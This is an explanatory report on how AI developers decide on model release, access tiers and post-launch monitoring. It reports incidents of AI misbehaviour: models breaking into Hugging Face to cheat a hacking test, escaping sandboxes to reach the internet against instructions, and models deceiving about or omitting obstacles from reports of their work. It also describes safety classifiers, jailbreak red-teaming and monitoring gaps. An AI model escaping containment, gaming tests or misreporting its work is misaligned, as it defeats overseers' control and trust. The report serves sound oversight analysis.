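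This rule has the advantage that it can take everything into account. It counts the unauthorised tool use as a harm and the drug research as a benefit, while a threshold or a safety case about catastrophic risk would consider neither. But the developer earns money from a release and most of the people exposed to the risk do not, so the developer has a reason to overestimate the benefits. Some people would also refuse to weigh harms against benefits at all, because they think a company has no right to expose others to a risk of mass death without their consent.

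### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's policy draws on all three rules. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, sets capability thresholds and recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each one. It also requires Anthropic to explain, in a document called a Risk Report, whether the benefits of its models justify their risks.

Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They share their decision, the report and the internal criticism with the board and the Long-Term Benefit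 Trust, a body Anthropic created to keep the company to its public mission. The board and the trust must approve the report only if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

The chief executive and the officer also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. Anthropic revised the policy four times in the five months after the February rewrite. The company has some checks on the two decision-makers. At least 200 employees receive the full report, staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and about once a year an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed its procedures, though not whether its decisions were right.

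A Risk Report describes the threats Anthropic considered, its evidence about each model's abilities and behaviour, and the safeguards in place. It estimates the remaining risk from each threat in absolute terms. Anthropic must also give an overall assessment, explain its judgement of risk and benefit, and report any notable departures from the practices it described last time.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer uses the company's risk assessments to decide whether to approve release decisions. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than at each launch, and a model launched between reports comes with a system card. If Anthropic judges a new model to be significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public, it must also publish an analysis of that model's risks. This schedule lets the company study several models together in more depth,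 but the fullest public account of the risks may be months old when a new model comes out.

The August report covered unreleased models as well as public ones. Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). It also disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and downgraded its verdict from February, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A threshold rule works only if the required safeguards are switched on.

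Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Anthropic now says it would strongly consider pausing, but commits to delays only in certain situations that depend on its competitors. Williams and Freund thought that dropping the implied promise made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. But they had already doubted that it would pause, and a footnote in the old policy contained an escape clause. On balance they preferred an honest account of the company's limits to a commitment it would not keep, though they pointed out that Anthropic was still largely "grading its own homework".

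### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and a model with Critical capability could open up new ones. Before release, a High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

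OpenAI staff write a Capabilities Report, which assesses whether the model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report, which covers the protections and how well they work. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, reviews both and judges how much risk remains. It can recommend release, more testing or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The committee can also delay a release until its safety concerns are met, according to the Dutch technology site Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*.

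The threshold determines when a model needs safeguards, but people still have to judge whether those safeguards reduce the risk enough. In early August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the highest level for cybersecurity. It therefore paused all work on the model that did not meet its stricter security requirements, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). It still released the model two days later, because it considered its new protections sufficient.

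### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a relevant level. That version also extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced abilities in AI research. For its Gemini models, Google combines automated safety tests with red-teaming by specialists and reports content safety separately from advanced capabilities, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

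### The Hugging Face incident and earlier reviews

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test of hacking ability, whose answers Hugging Face hosted. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both running without their usual guardrails. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* also describes an incident that OpenAI had disclosed a day earlier, in which an unreleased model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted the results on GitHub.

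A safety review just before launch would have come too late to prevent either incident. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the Hugging Face break-in to a new aeroplane crashing during a test flight and hitting people who were not passengers.

Some risks are higher inside the company than after launch. An employee or an intruder could misuse the helpful-only versions that developers keep for testing. Staff also use models to write the code that trains and monitors later models. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code. A misaligned model doing this work could falsify results or misdirect researchers. Internal deployment is therefore a risk decision even if the developer never releases the model.

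OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Under any rule that matches safeguards to a model's estimated abilities, the safeguards will be too weak if the estimate is too low. Developers can reduce this risk by acting as soon as they cannot rule out a dangerous ability, as OpenAI did with Astra in August, but they may still rule out something that the model can do.

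After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, but OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes the monitoring OpenAI then required whenever models at least as capable as Sol use tools in training or tests. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The system adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it monitors.

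These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a flaw in the set-up of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IThome (2026). OpenAI has also built a system that can halt output from its research models within 35 seconds of a stop order.

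Eight days after the escape, OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases in training. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists their main elements, including tests of alignment, containment, monitoring, written dissents, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Mowshowitz thought the list would be a large improvement if OpenAI fully followed it, but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wanted the board and technical staff to be able to veto a training run. The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, so a model could pass this review and still need a separate decision before staff or customers used it.

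OpenAI now separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review between stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes a different main protection for each stage. During research, the company mainly keeps models in isolated environments. At internal deployment, staff can give a model access to the wider internet, workplace messages, code and company systems, so isolation protects less and OpenAI relies more on alignment tests and close monitoring. At release, it also has to deal with misuse by many outsiders.

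Anthropic also reviews models before deploying them internally, a process it describes in its August Risk Report. Under its policy, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed. The public may therefore learn about those risks only after staff have started using the model.

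In August, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework to cover both training and deployment. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later said that earlier frameworks had focused on the risks of deploying finished models, according to Business Today's *'No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness'*. As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework. Its system card for GPT-6.2, released in November, still uses the High and Critical thresholds.

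### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.1 was not one of the models whose training OpenAI had paused after the escape a week earlier, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI scraps debut of AI model as it sets new guardrails*.

In a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Mowshowitz, Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had become worse than GPT-6 Astra on both criteria it missed. It was more deceptive about what it had and had not done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI's researchers had raised these concerns during internal testing. The company hoped to train the same base model further and use it for later versions of GPT-6.

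OpenAI was applying a standard for the model's own behaviour, which users would also care about. A capability threshold does not explain the decision, because the company had already released GPT-6 Astra with a Critical rating. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business and said the model would not have been good for users. Safety and commercial interest both favoured the decision, so the case is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if they conflicted. OpenAI also lost little by delaying, because the previous model was only weeks old.

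OpenAI showed that it was willing to cancel a launch over test results and say so publicly. But the accounts in CBS News and The Business Times give no test scores and no cut-off for either criterion. They also don't mention what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, who made the final decision, or whether staff could keep using the model.

Some of this information would have helped outsiders understand OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the November system card, in which OpenAI reported that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This resembles one of the two problems that had led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1, though it is narrower than deception in general. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 anyway. Without comparable figures for GPT-6.1, outsiders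 cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 was clearly more honest or whether OpenAI had accepted a similar fault.

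## Choosing who gets access, and to what

A developer releasing a model must also choose who can use it and which parts of it they receive. A model that is too risky to give to everyone may be safe enough for a few hundred vetted organisations, or for the public with some of its abilities blocked. The choice also affects how much outsiders can learn about the model and whether the developer can later reverse the decision.

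### Six levels of access

Solaiman described release as a gradient with six levels, from models that nobody outside the developer can use to models whose components are all public. Whether a developer can reverse its choice of level depends mainly on whether anyone else holds the weights.

| Level | What outsiders can study | What the developer still controls | Can it reverse the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
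| Fully closed | Only what the developer publishes or demonstrates | Everything | Yes, it can open the model later |
| Gradual or staged | Whatever the current stage allows | The timing and form of later stages | It can cancel later stages, but can undo earlier ones only if it kept the weights |
| Hosted | Answers to prompts typed into a website or app | Weights, filters, features and accounts | Yes, for future use |
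| Cloud or API | Answers to large numbers of automated prompts, and sometimes the effects of extra training | Weights, filters, usage limits and accounts | Yes, for future use |
| Downloadable | The weights, the network's internal activity and modified versions | Parts it has withheld, such as training data | No |
| Fully open | All of the above, plus training data, code and documentation | Almost nothing | No |

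At the closed end, outsiders may not know that a model exists. If the developer announces the model, the developer can choose flattering examples. Solaiman mentions image generators whose developers showed only animals or human silhouettes, from which researchers can learn little about how a model depicts different groups of people. BLOOM, a multilingual language model that more than 1,000 researchers built in public, is at the open end. When a model is fully open, outsiders can search its training data for the source of its behaviour, which they cannot do with the weights alone.

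Staged release describes when a model is released, so each stage uses one of the other forms of release. A stage can end earlier than the developer planned. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model before publishing the weights, but someone leaked the weights 12 days after launch. Solaiman estimated that substantial research on a system's social effects takes at least weeks, and sometimes years.

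An API allows more research than a website because software can send thousands of prompts and record the answers. Outsiders could use a testing tool from EleutherAI, a research collective, to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models behind OpenAI's API, but they could not look inside the models.

Developers can also gate a model, which means approving each user. A developer that hosts the model can revoke that approval. Gating a download is much less reliable, because an approved user can pass the weights on to someone else.

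Even a developer that hosts its own model cannot completely undo a release. In distillation, people train another model on the original's answers, and the new model keeps what it learned even after the developer withdraws the original. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* (2026) describes distillation on an industrial scale, often through thousands of fake accounts.

### Who can use what is released

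Even when a model is available to everyone, most people may be unable to use it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) identified three things that determine who can use a released model. Resourcing is the hardware and money needed to run it. Technical usability is how easily people can operate it, for example through a chat window. Utility covers qualities such as the languages it handles and how well the developer has documented it.

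Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, shows how much access can depend on having the hardware to run a model. At its original precision, each parameter takes up two bytes, so the weights need 810 gigabytes of memory. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so holding the weights takes at least 11 chips. Processing the longest inputs the model accepts takes another 123 gigabytes, which raises the minimum to 12 chips. At about $25,000 each, those 12 chips cost $300,000. A compressed version runs on eight, which cost $200,000.

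Many users would rent chips or pay another company to run the model. At early 2025 prices, a million tokens of input cost $5 for Llama and $3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights Anthropic keeps secret, so a small laboratory that only wanted answers to prompts could use the closed model more cheaply. The open model was better for a laboratory that wanted to study the network and could afford the hardware. Costs also fall quickly as models get smaller. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 can run on a personal computer.

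Easier access increases both beneficial use and misuse. Solaiman and colleagues point to simple apps built on image generators, which people with no technical skill have used to make fake intimate images of others. High running costs shut out some university researchers, but they also deter some attackers.

### Mythos for some, Fable for everyone

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through its Project Glasswing programme. The partners used the model to look for flaws in their own software. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws before the company invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic chose partners whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked successfully. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect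 more than 100 million people, according to Business Standard's *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos* (2026).

On 9 June Anthropic launched the first Fable and Mythos pair. The public got Fable 5, and Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. Fable's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation attempts. When they detect one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic said it had made the safeguards broader than it wanted so that it could release the model sooner. The safeguards diverted most biology and chemistry requests.

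Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, a jailbreak that defeated the classifiers would give an outsider something close to Mythos. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours attacking Fable 5 in a bug bounty, which pays people for flaws they report, and found no universal jailbreak. The UK's AISI made progress towards one in a short first round of testing.

Anthropic had narrowed the safeguards by September. The company said the new cybersecurity classifiers blocked 60% fewer harmless requests, partly because Fable 5.1 was now allowed to look for software flaws, though not to write attacks that use them. The biology classifiers interrupted 85% fewer harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. Fable still passed requests about professional life sciences research to an Opus model.

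OpenAI similarly gives only vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners unrestricted access to its models with strong hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

### How Anthropic vets users

Anthropic originally picked its Glasswing partners itself. Security professionals can now apply for access under the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Since October the programme has had three tiers, which cover Mythos and some of the company's other models.

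| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, finding and confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks on systems, building attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

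Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work. Red Team applicants also need evidence of experience, such as professional certificates or credit for finding a known flaw. An in-house team must also confirm that someone with authority over the target approves every test. Anthropic reviews Specialized applications with the US government. Anthropic bans some uses in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, and can withdraw access if it sees a violation.

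These checks are better at establishing who an applicant is than what they will do with the model. Anthropic also relies on organisations to attest that they have certain protections, such as background checks for Red Team users. A dishonest employee or someone using a stolen account could still get through, which is one reason to cap the number of users. By default, Anthropic keeps 30 days of data from Mythos users to look for misuse.

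Restricting access has already failed at least once. The Next Web reported that unauthorised people gained access to Mythos through private channels soon after its limited launch in April.

### What the split costs those left out

Most Fable users lose little. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of difficult programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. People who work entirely within a restricted subject lose much more. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, from August 2026, offered academics credits and discounts but still limited researchers in biology and chemistry to Opus models. AI researchers had objected to the rerouting as soon as Fable 5 came out, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* (2026).

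Anthropic then set up a separate verification programme for life scientists, with the US government as a partner. When Mythos 5.1 launched in September, only US organisations could use it. By November, Mythos 5.2 was available to vetted life scientists as well as security teams, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

In cybersecurity, lacking access to a model can make an organisation less safe. Partners can use it to find and fix their own flaws, while everyone else must wait for help or for a public model that can do the same work. The Next Web's *Europe’s finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model* (2026) described this as a competitive and security disadvantage for European banks, many of which run on old, interconnected systems. Small software projects face a similar problem. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* (2026) argued that the best security tools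 must not go only to organisations with money and staff, because volunteers maintain much of the software that critical infrastructure uses. The programme was meant to give those maintainers access too.

Access can also depend on a foreign government. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was invited to join Glasswing but lost its invitation in June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict its newest models, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* (2026). Two weeks later the government let more than 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again but did not publish the full list, according to the Financial Express's *US allows Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for ‘trusted partners’* (2026).

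A company may also use safety restrictions to protect its business. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), a commentary published by DeepLearning.AI, called the split between Mythos and Fable reasonable while security teams continued their work, but objected to Anthropic limiting Fable's help for people building technology that might compete with its own. Distillation raises both safety and business concerns, since it can produce a capable model without safeguards and can also produce a cheaper rival.

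### What open weights offer

Researchers with a model's weights can examine its internal activity, change parts of it and see what happens. They can also repeat an experiment years later on the same version, whereas a company can alter or retire a hosted model. Hospitals and others with sensitive data can run the model on their own machines without sending anything to its developer. Users can also train the model further for their own purposes, and heavy users may save money in the long run.

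Open weights also increase competition, because a company can build a product without training a model from scratch or depending on a rival's API. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes Chinese developers' open-weight models as unavoidable in the global market. DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released its R1 model little more than two years after ChatGPT came out. Investors reacted by selling Nvidia shares, and Nvidia had the largest one-day loss in value of any company in US stock market history.

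For governments, the main attraction of downloadable models may be independence. After the US order in June 2026, India's electronics and IT secretary asked Washington for assurances that it would not block advanced AI systems without warning. A country that has downloaded a model does not need that assurance for its copy, though it may still depend on foreign chips, and on foreign developers for the next version.

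### Removable safeguards and no recall

Anyone with a model's weights can train it to stop refusing requests, and can run it without any filters the developer published with it. The developer can forbid harmful uses in a licence, but has no technical means of enforcing it on a private machine.

If the developer later finds a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but someone who wants to misuse the model has reason to keep the old one. The developer therefore has to consider what people might do with the model for as long as copies exist, including with training methods that nobody has invented yet.

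Testing the finished model is not enough for an open-weight release. Developers of earlier open-weight models mainly estimated possible harm by measuring how often a model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, pointed out that this tests only the released version, not what an attacker could turn it into.

### The test of gpt-oss

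Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI therefore took the role of an attacker before the company released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. They assumed the attacker was a skilled group that had millions of dollars to spend on computing and could train an existing model further, but could not build one as good from scratch. The researchers called their two-part method malicious fine-tuning.

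The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its general abilities stayed about the same. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, with help from web searches, and separately in hacking. OpenAI did not release the altered models.

The researchers compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below its High threshold in both areas. They also compared the biology results with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

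In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. Extra training helped much less in hacking. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but not for an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

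OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High capability even after this training, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most biology tests. It released the model based on both findings, one about absolute risk and one about marginal risk.

This was a much more demanding test than counting refusals, because the attackers had OpenAI's own training methods. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data was limited and their tools were fairly simple, so a better-equipped group might get more out of the model. When they compared gpt-oss with other open models, they did not give those models the same malicious training, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. The test could cover only the methods available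 in 2025, but the weights will remain available indefinitely.

Wallace and colleagues also warned against relying on marginal risk alone. If each new open model scores 3 points higher than the best existing one on a 100-point test of dangerous ability, each release adds little, but after ten releases the best open model scores 30 points higher. A developer that looked only at each increase on its own would never find a reason to stop. The researchers expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High threshold, and that developers would then need new methods, such as ways to stop people retraining a model for certain tasks.

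### What Chinese developers disclose

Leading Chinese developers publish much less about their tests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence gathered up to 3 June, found no details of tests for biological or chemical risk in the documentation for DeepSeek's V4, Z.ai's GLM-5 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. None of the three companies had published a safety framework. Of the three, only Z.ai answered the institute's survey, and Alibaba disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. The French company Mistral also reported nothing on biological or chemical risk for Mistral Large 3.

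A developer may test its models without publishing the results. In September 2025, the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks'* cited a person familiar with the matter as saying that DeepSeek had tested its models internally. CAICT, a Chinese research institute, evaluated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) in July 2025 and rated nine of them medium risk. Most of the safety results CAICT reports do not identify the model, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so people choosing a model cannot use them to compare specific options.

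Chinese law requires security assessments before launch, but in mid-2026 no binding national rule explicitly covered frontier risks such as help with biological weapons. Outsiders can download an open model and test it themselves, which partly makes up for the missing documentation. But they can test it only after release, when it is too late to withhold the weights.

### Concentrated power and spreading danger

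The main argument against closed release is that it leaves too much power with a few organisations. According to Solaiman, only organisations with vast amounts of data, computing power and money can build the most powerful systems. If they also keep those systems closed, they decide how the systems behave and have great influence over what the field works on. Many of these companies are in Western countries but have users all over the world, who may have to accept the companies' cultural assumptions. Gated access does not solve this, because the company still decides who gets access.

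The best reply is that publishing weights spreads power less than it seems to. People who download a large model still need expensive hardware to run it, and they cannot build its successor. A company can also share many of the benefits without publishing the weights, for example by letting volunteer maintainers use Mythos or giving academics cheap access. This reply is persuasive about the benefits of using a model but less so about independence, because the company or its government can withdraw hosted access, as ENISA discovered.

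The main argument against open release is that it gives dangerous abilities to everyone at once, including people whom no vetting programme would approve. They can remove the safeguards and use the model in private, and nobody can take it back.

Supporters of open release can answer that the marginal risk is often small, because closed models also leak and people can jailbreak or distil them. This answer was fairly strong for gpt-oss, which had close open-weight competitors, but it is much weaker for a model well ahead of anything people can download. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) reports that DeepSeek itself estimated V4 was about three to six months behind the leading models, and adds that the real gap might be growing.

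As with GPT-2, closed release mainly gains time if others keep catching up, and how much that time helps depends on what defenders do with it. More than 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched when The Next Web reported on the European finance ministers.

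## Monitoring a model after launch

Once a model is public, its developer can see how people use it. A developer that hosts the model can check requests as they arrive, search stored conversations for misuse and close accounts. It also hears about problems from users, security researchers and other outsiders. If a problem comes from the model itself, the developer has to decide whether to change, restrict or withdraw the model.

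### What a developer learns only from use

Developers test models in controlled settings that cannot reproduce everything people will do with them. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, wrote that testing is also limited because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time and because companies build it into larger systems whose other parts also affect the outcome. NIST, the US standards agency, published their report, which drew on three workshops and 87 papers.

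Criminals and spies also find uses that a test of the model alone would miss. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected Russian espionage group that set up AI agents to monitor whether security products had detected its malware. When a product had, the agents rewrote the malware until the products no longer recognised it. A capability test might have shown that the model could rewrite malware, but not that someone would automate the whole cycle, with people stepping in mainly to adjust the instructions.

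New attacks on a model's safeguards appear after launch too, because attackers can then practise on the finished product. Heavy use also exposes faults too rare to show up even in a large test.

Some harms develop slowly. Over months, a person may come to depend on a chatbot for company or decisions, even though no single conversation looks alarming. Anthropic researchers searched 1.5 million Claude conversations for related problems, according to The Biggish's *Anthropic finds AI assistants distort reality in 1-in-1,300 conversations, rates climbing*. In about 1 in 1,300, Claude seriously distorted the user's view of reality. In about 1 in 6,000, it wrote a complete script for a decision and the user followed it word for word. These figures count conversations, so they do not show how many people became dependent or what happened to them later. A developer would have to follow the same people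 over time to find that out, which means keeping more of their personal data.

### From a suspicious request to a closed account

If someone words a request for help making a chemical weapon so that a hosted model does not refuse, the next safeguard is a real-time classifier. Anthropic runs several classifiers alongside a conversation, each designed to detect a different kind of harm.

Anthropic has designed a two-stage check for exchanges related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. First, a probe screens every exchange by running a simple calculation on the internal numbers the model produces as it writes, which takes almost no extra computation. If the probe finds an exchange suspicious, a more powerful classifier helps to judge it by reading the request and the answer together. Anthropic's earlier classifiers read the two separately, and attackers got past them by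 having the model use innocent code words for dangerous chemicals.

The new design is also cheaper to run and refuses fewer harmless queries. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version added 23.7% to computing costs and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. The new one adds about 1% to costs and refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the 0.05% as the share of all traffic that the system flagged while running in the background. The two measures should be close, since nearly all traffic is harmless.

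Red-teamers made 198,000 attempts to break the new system over more than 1,700 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and one serious weakness, defined as an attack that draws detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. The tests covered only these four types of weapon. Detecting a request for help with fraud would depend on other classifiers, and Anthropic gives no comparable figures for those.

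Later automated review can be slower and more thorough, because nobody is waiting for an answer. In October 2024, Anthropic proposed having a small, cheap model scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Anthropic would then use the jailbreaks it found to retrain the real-time classifiers. Later review can also connect requests that look harmless on their own. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from OpenAI, in which a user asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another.

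People investigate some of the cases that the automated systems flag. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI said it looks for "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". An investigator might check whether several accounts share a payment method or work on the same target, then recommend a warning, a suspension or a ban.

Developers close very large numbers of accounts. Anthropic banned 11.4 million between January and June 2026. In the same period, it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of the appeals. In the previous six months, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3%. The rise could mean that Anthropic banned more people by mistake or that it reviewed appeals more generously. Most banned users did not appeal, so neither percentage is an error rate for all bans. Anthropic also does not break the total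 down by reason, and it can ban people just for using Claude from an unsupported country, so the total is weak evidence of how common dangerous misuse is.

One account that went through all these steps belonged to the suspect in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI told a Canadian minister in a letter that its automated system had detected the account, staff had reviewed it, and the company had banned it in June 2025. Staff also considered telling the police, but OpenAI decided it had not found credible and imminent planning. Eight months later, according to police, the 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026).

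About a dozen employees had reviewed the activity and some had wanted to contact the police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by the law firm Edelson, which is critical of OpenAI. Sam Altman later apologised for not alerting the police, DW reported. The classifier and the reviewers had both identified the account, and the disagreement was about how much evidence justifies calling the police. OpenAI has argued that referring users too often could distress young people when officers turn up unannounced. But if a developer bans a user without a referral, it can no longer see what that person does next.

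### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 conversations is dangerous, and that a classifier catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In 10 million conversations:

- 100 are dangerous, and the classifier catches 99 of them.
- 9,999,900 are harmless, and the classifier flags about 10,000 of them.

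That is about 100 false alarms for each true one, so a flagged conversation has a 1% chance of being dangerous. If a person needed five minutes to read each flagged conversation, reading all of them would take about 840 hours, or 21 weeks of full-time work. Halving the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would still leave about 50 false alarms for each true one.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If a stronger classifier catches 95% of the dangerous conversations it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it passes on about 94 dangerous conversations and 100 harmless ones, which a person could read in about 16 hours. However, the two stages together miss six dangerous conversations, compared with one for the first stage alone. The second stage will also remove fewer false alarms if both classifiers make the same mistakes, such as reacting to alarming words in a crime novel.

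The developer cannot easily check the 99%. After the first stage, nearly 10 million conversations remain unflagged, and only one of them is dangerous. Someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have a 0.1% chance of finding it. Developers therefore rely mainly on attacks that they or their red-teamers invented to estimate how much their classifiers miss, and these may not resemble the attacks that get through.

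For material already identified, a developer can avoid much of this problem by looking for exact copies. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports of child sexual exploitation to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such reports, in the first half of 2026. It found 12,614 of those cases by comparing the digital fingerprints of uploaded files with those of known images. A classifier for new images found another 2,018.

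A monitor that has stopped working also produces no alarms. Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for its contractors for 11 months, and the setting that disabled blocking also disabled logging, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan everything the contractors had sent, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 from the red-teaming, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that other gaps it did not know about were now more likely. A developer can guard against this kind of failure by regularly sending requests that should set off an alarm and checking that they do.

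### Other ways of finding problems

Bug bounties reach people who are willing to spend a long time on a single weakness. When Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack the older classifiers, the participants found four jailbreaks that worked on every test question, after an average of 27 hours each. But a bounty covers only the faults the developer has offered to pay for, and some people would rather use a flaw than report it, while others do both. One extortionist in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into.

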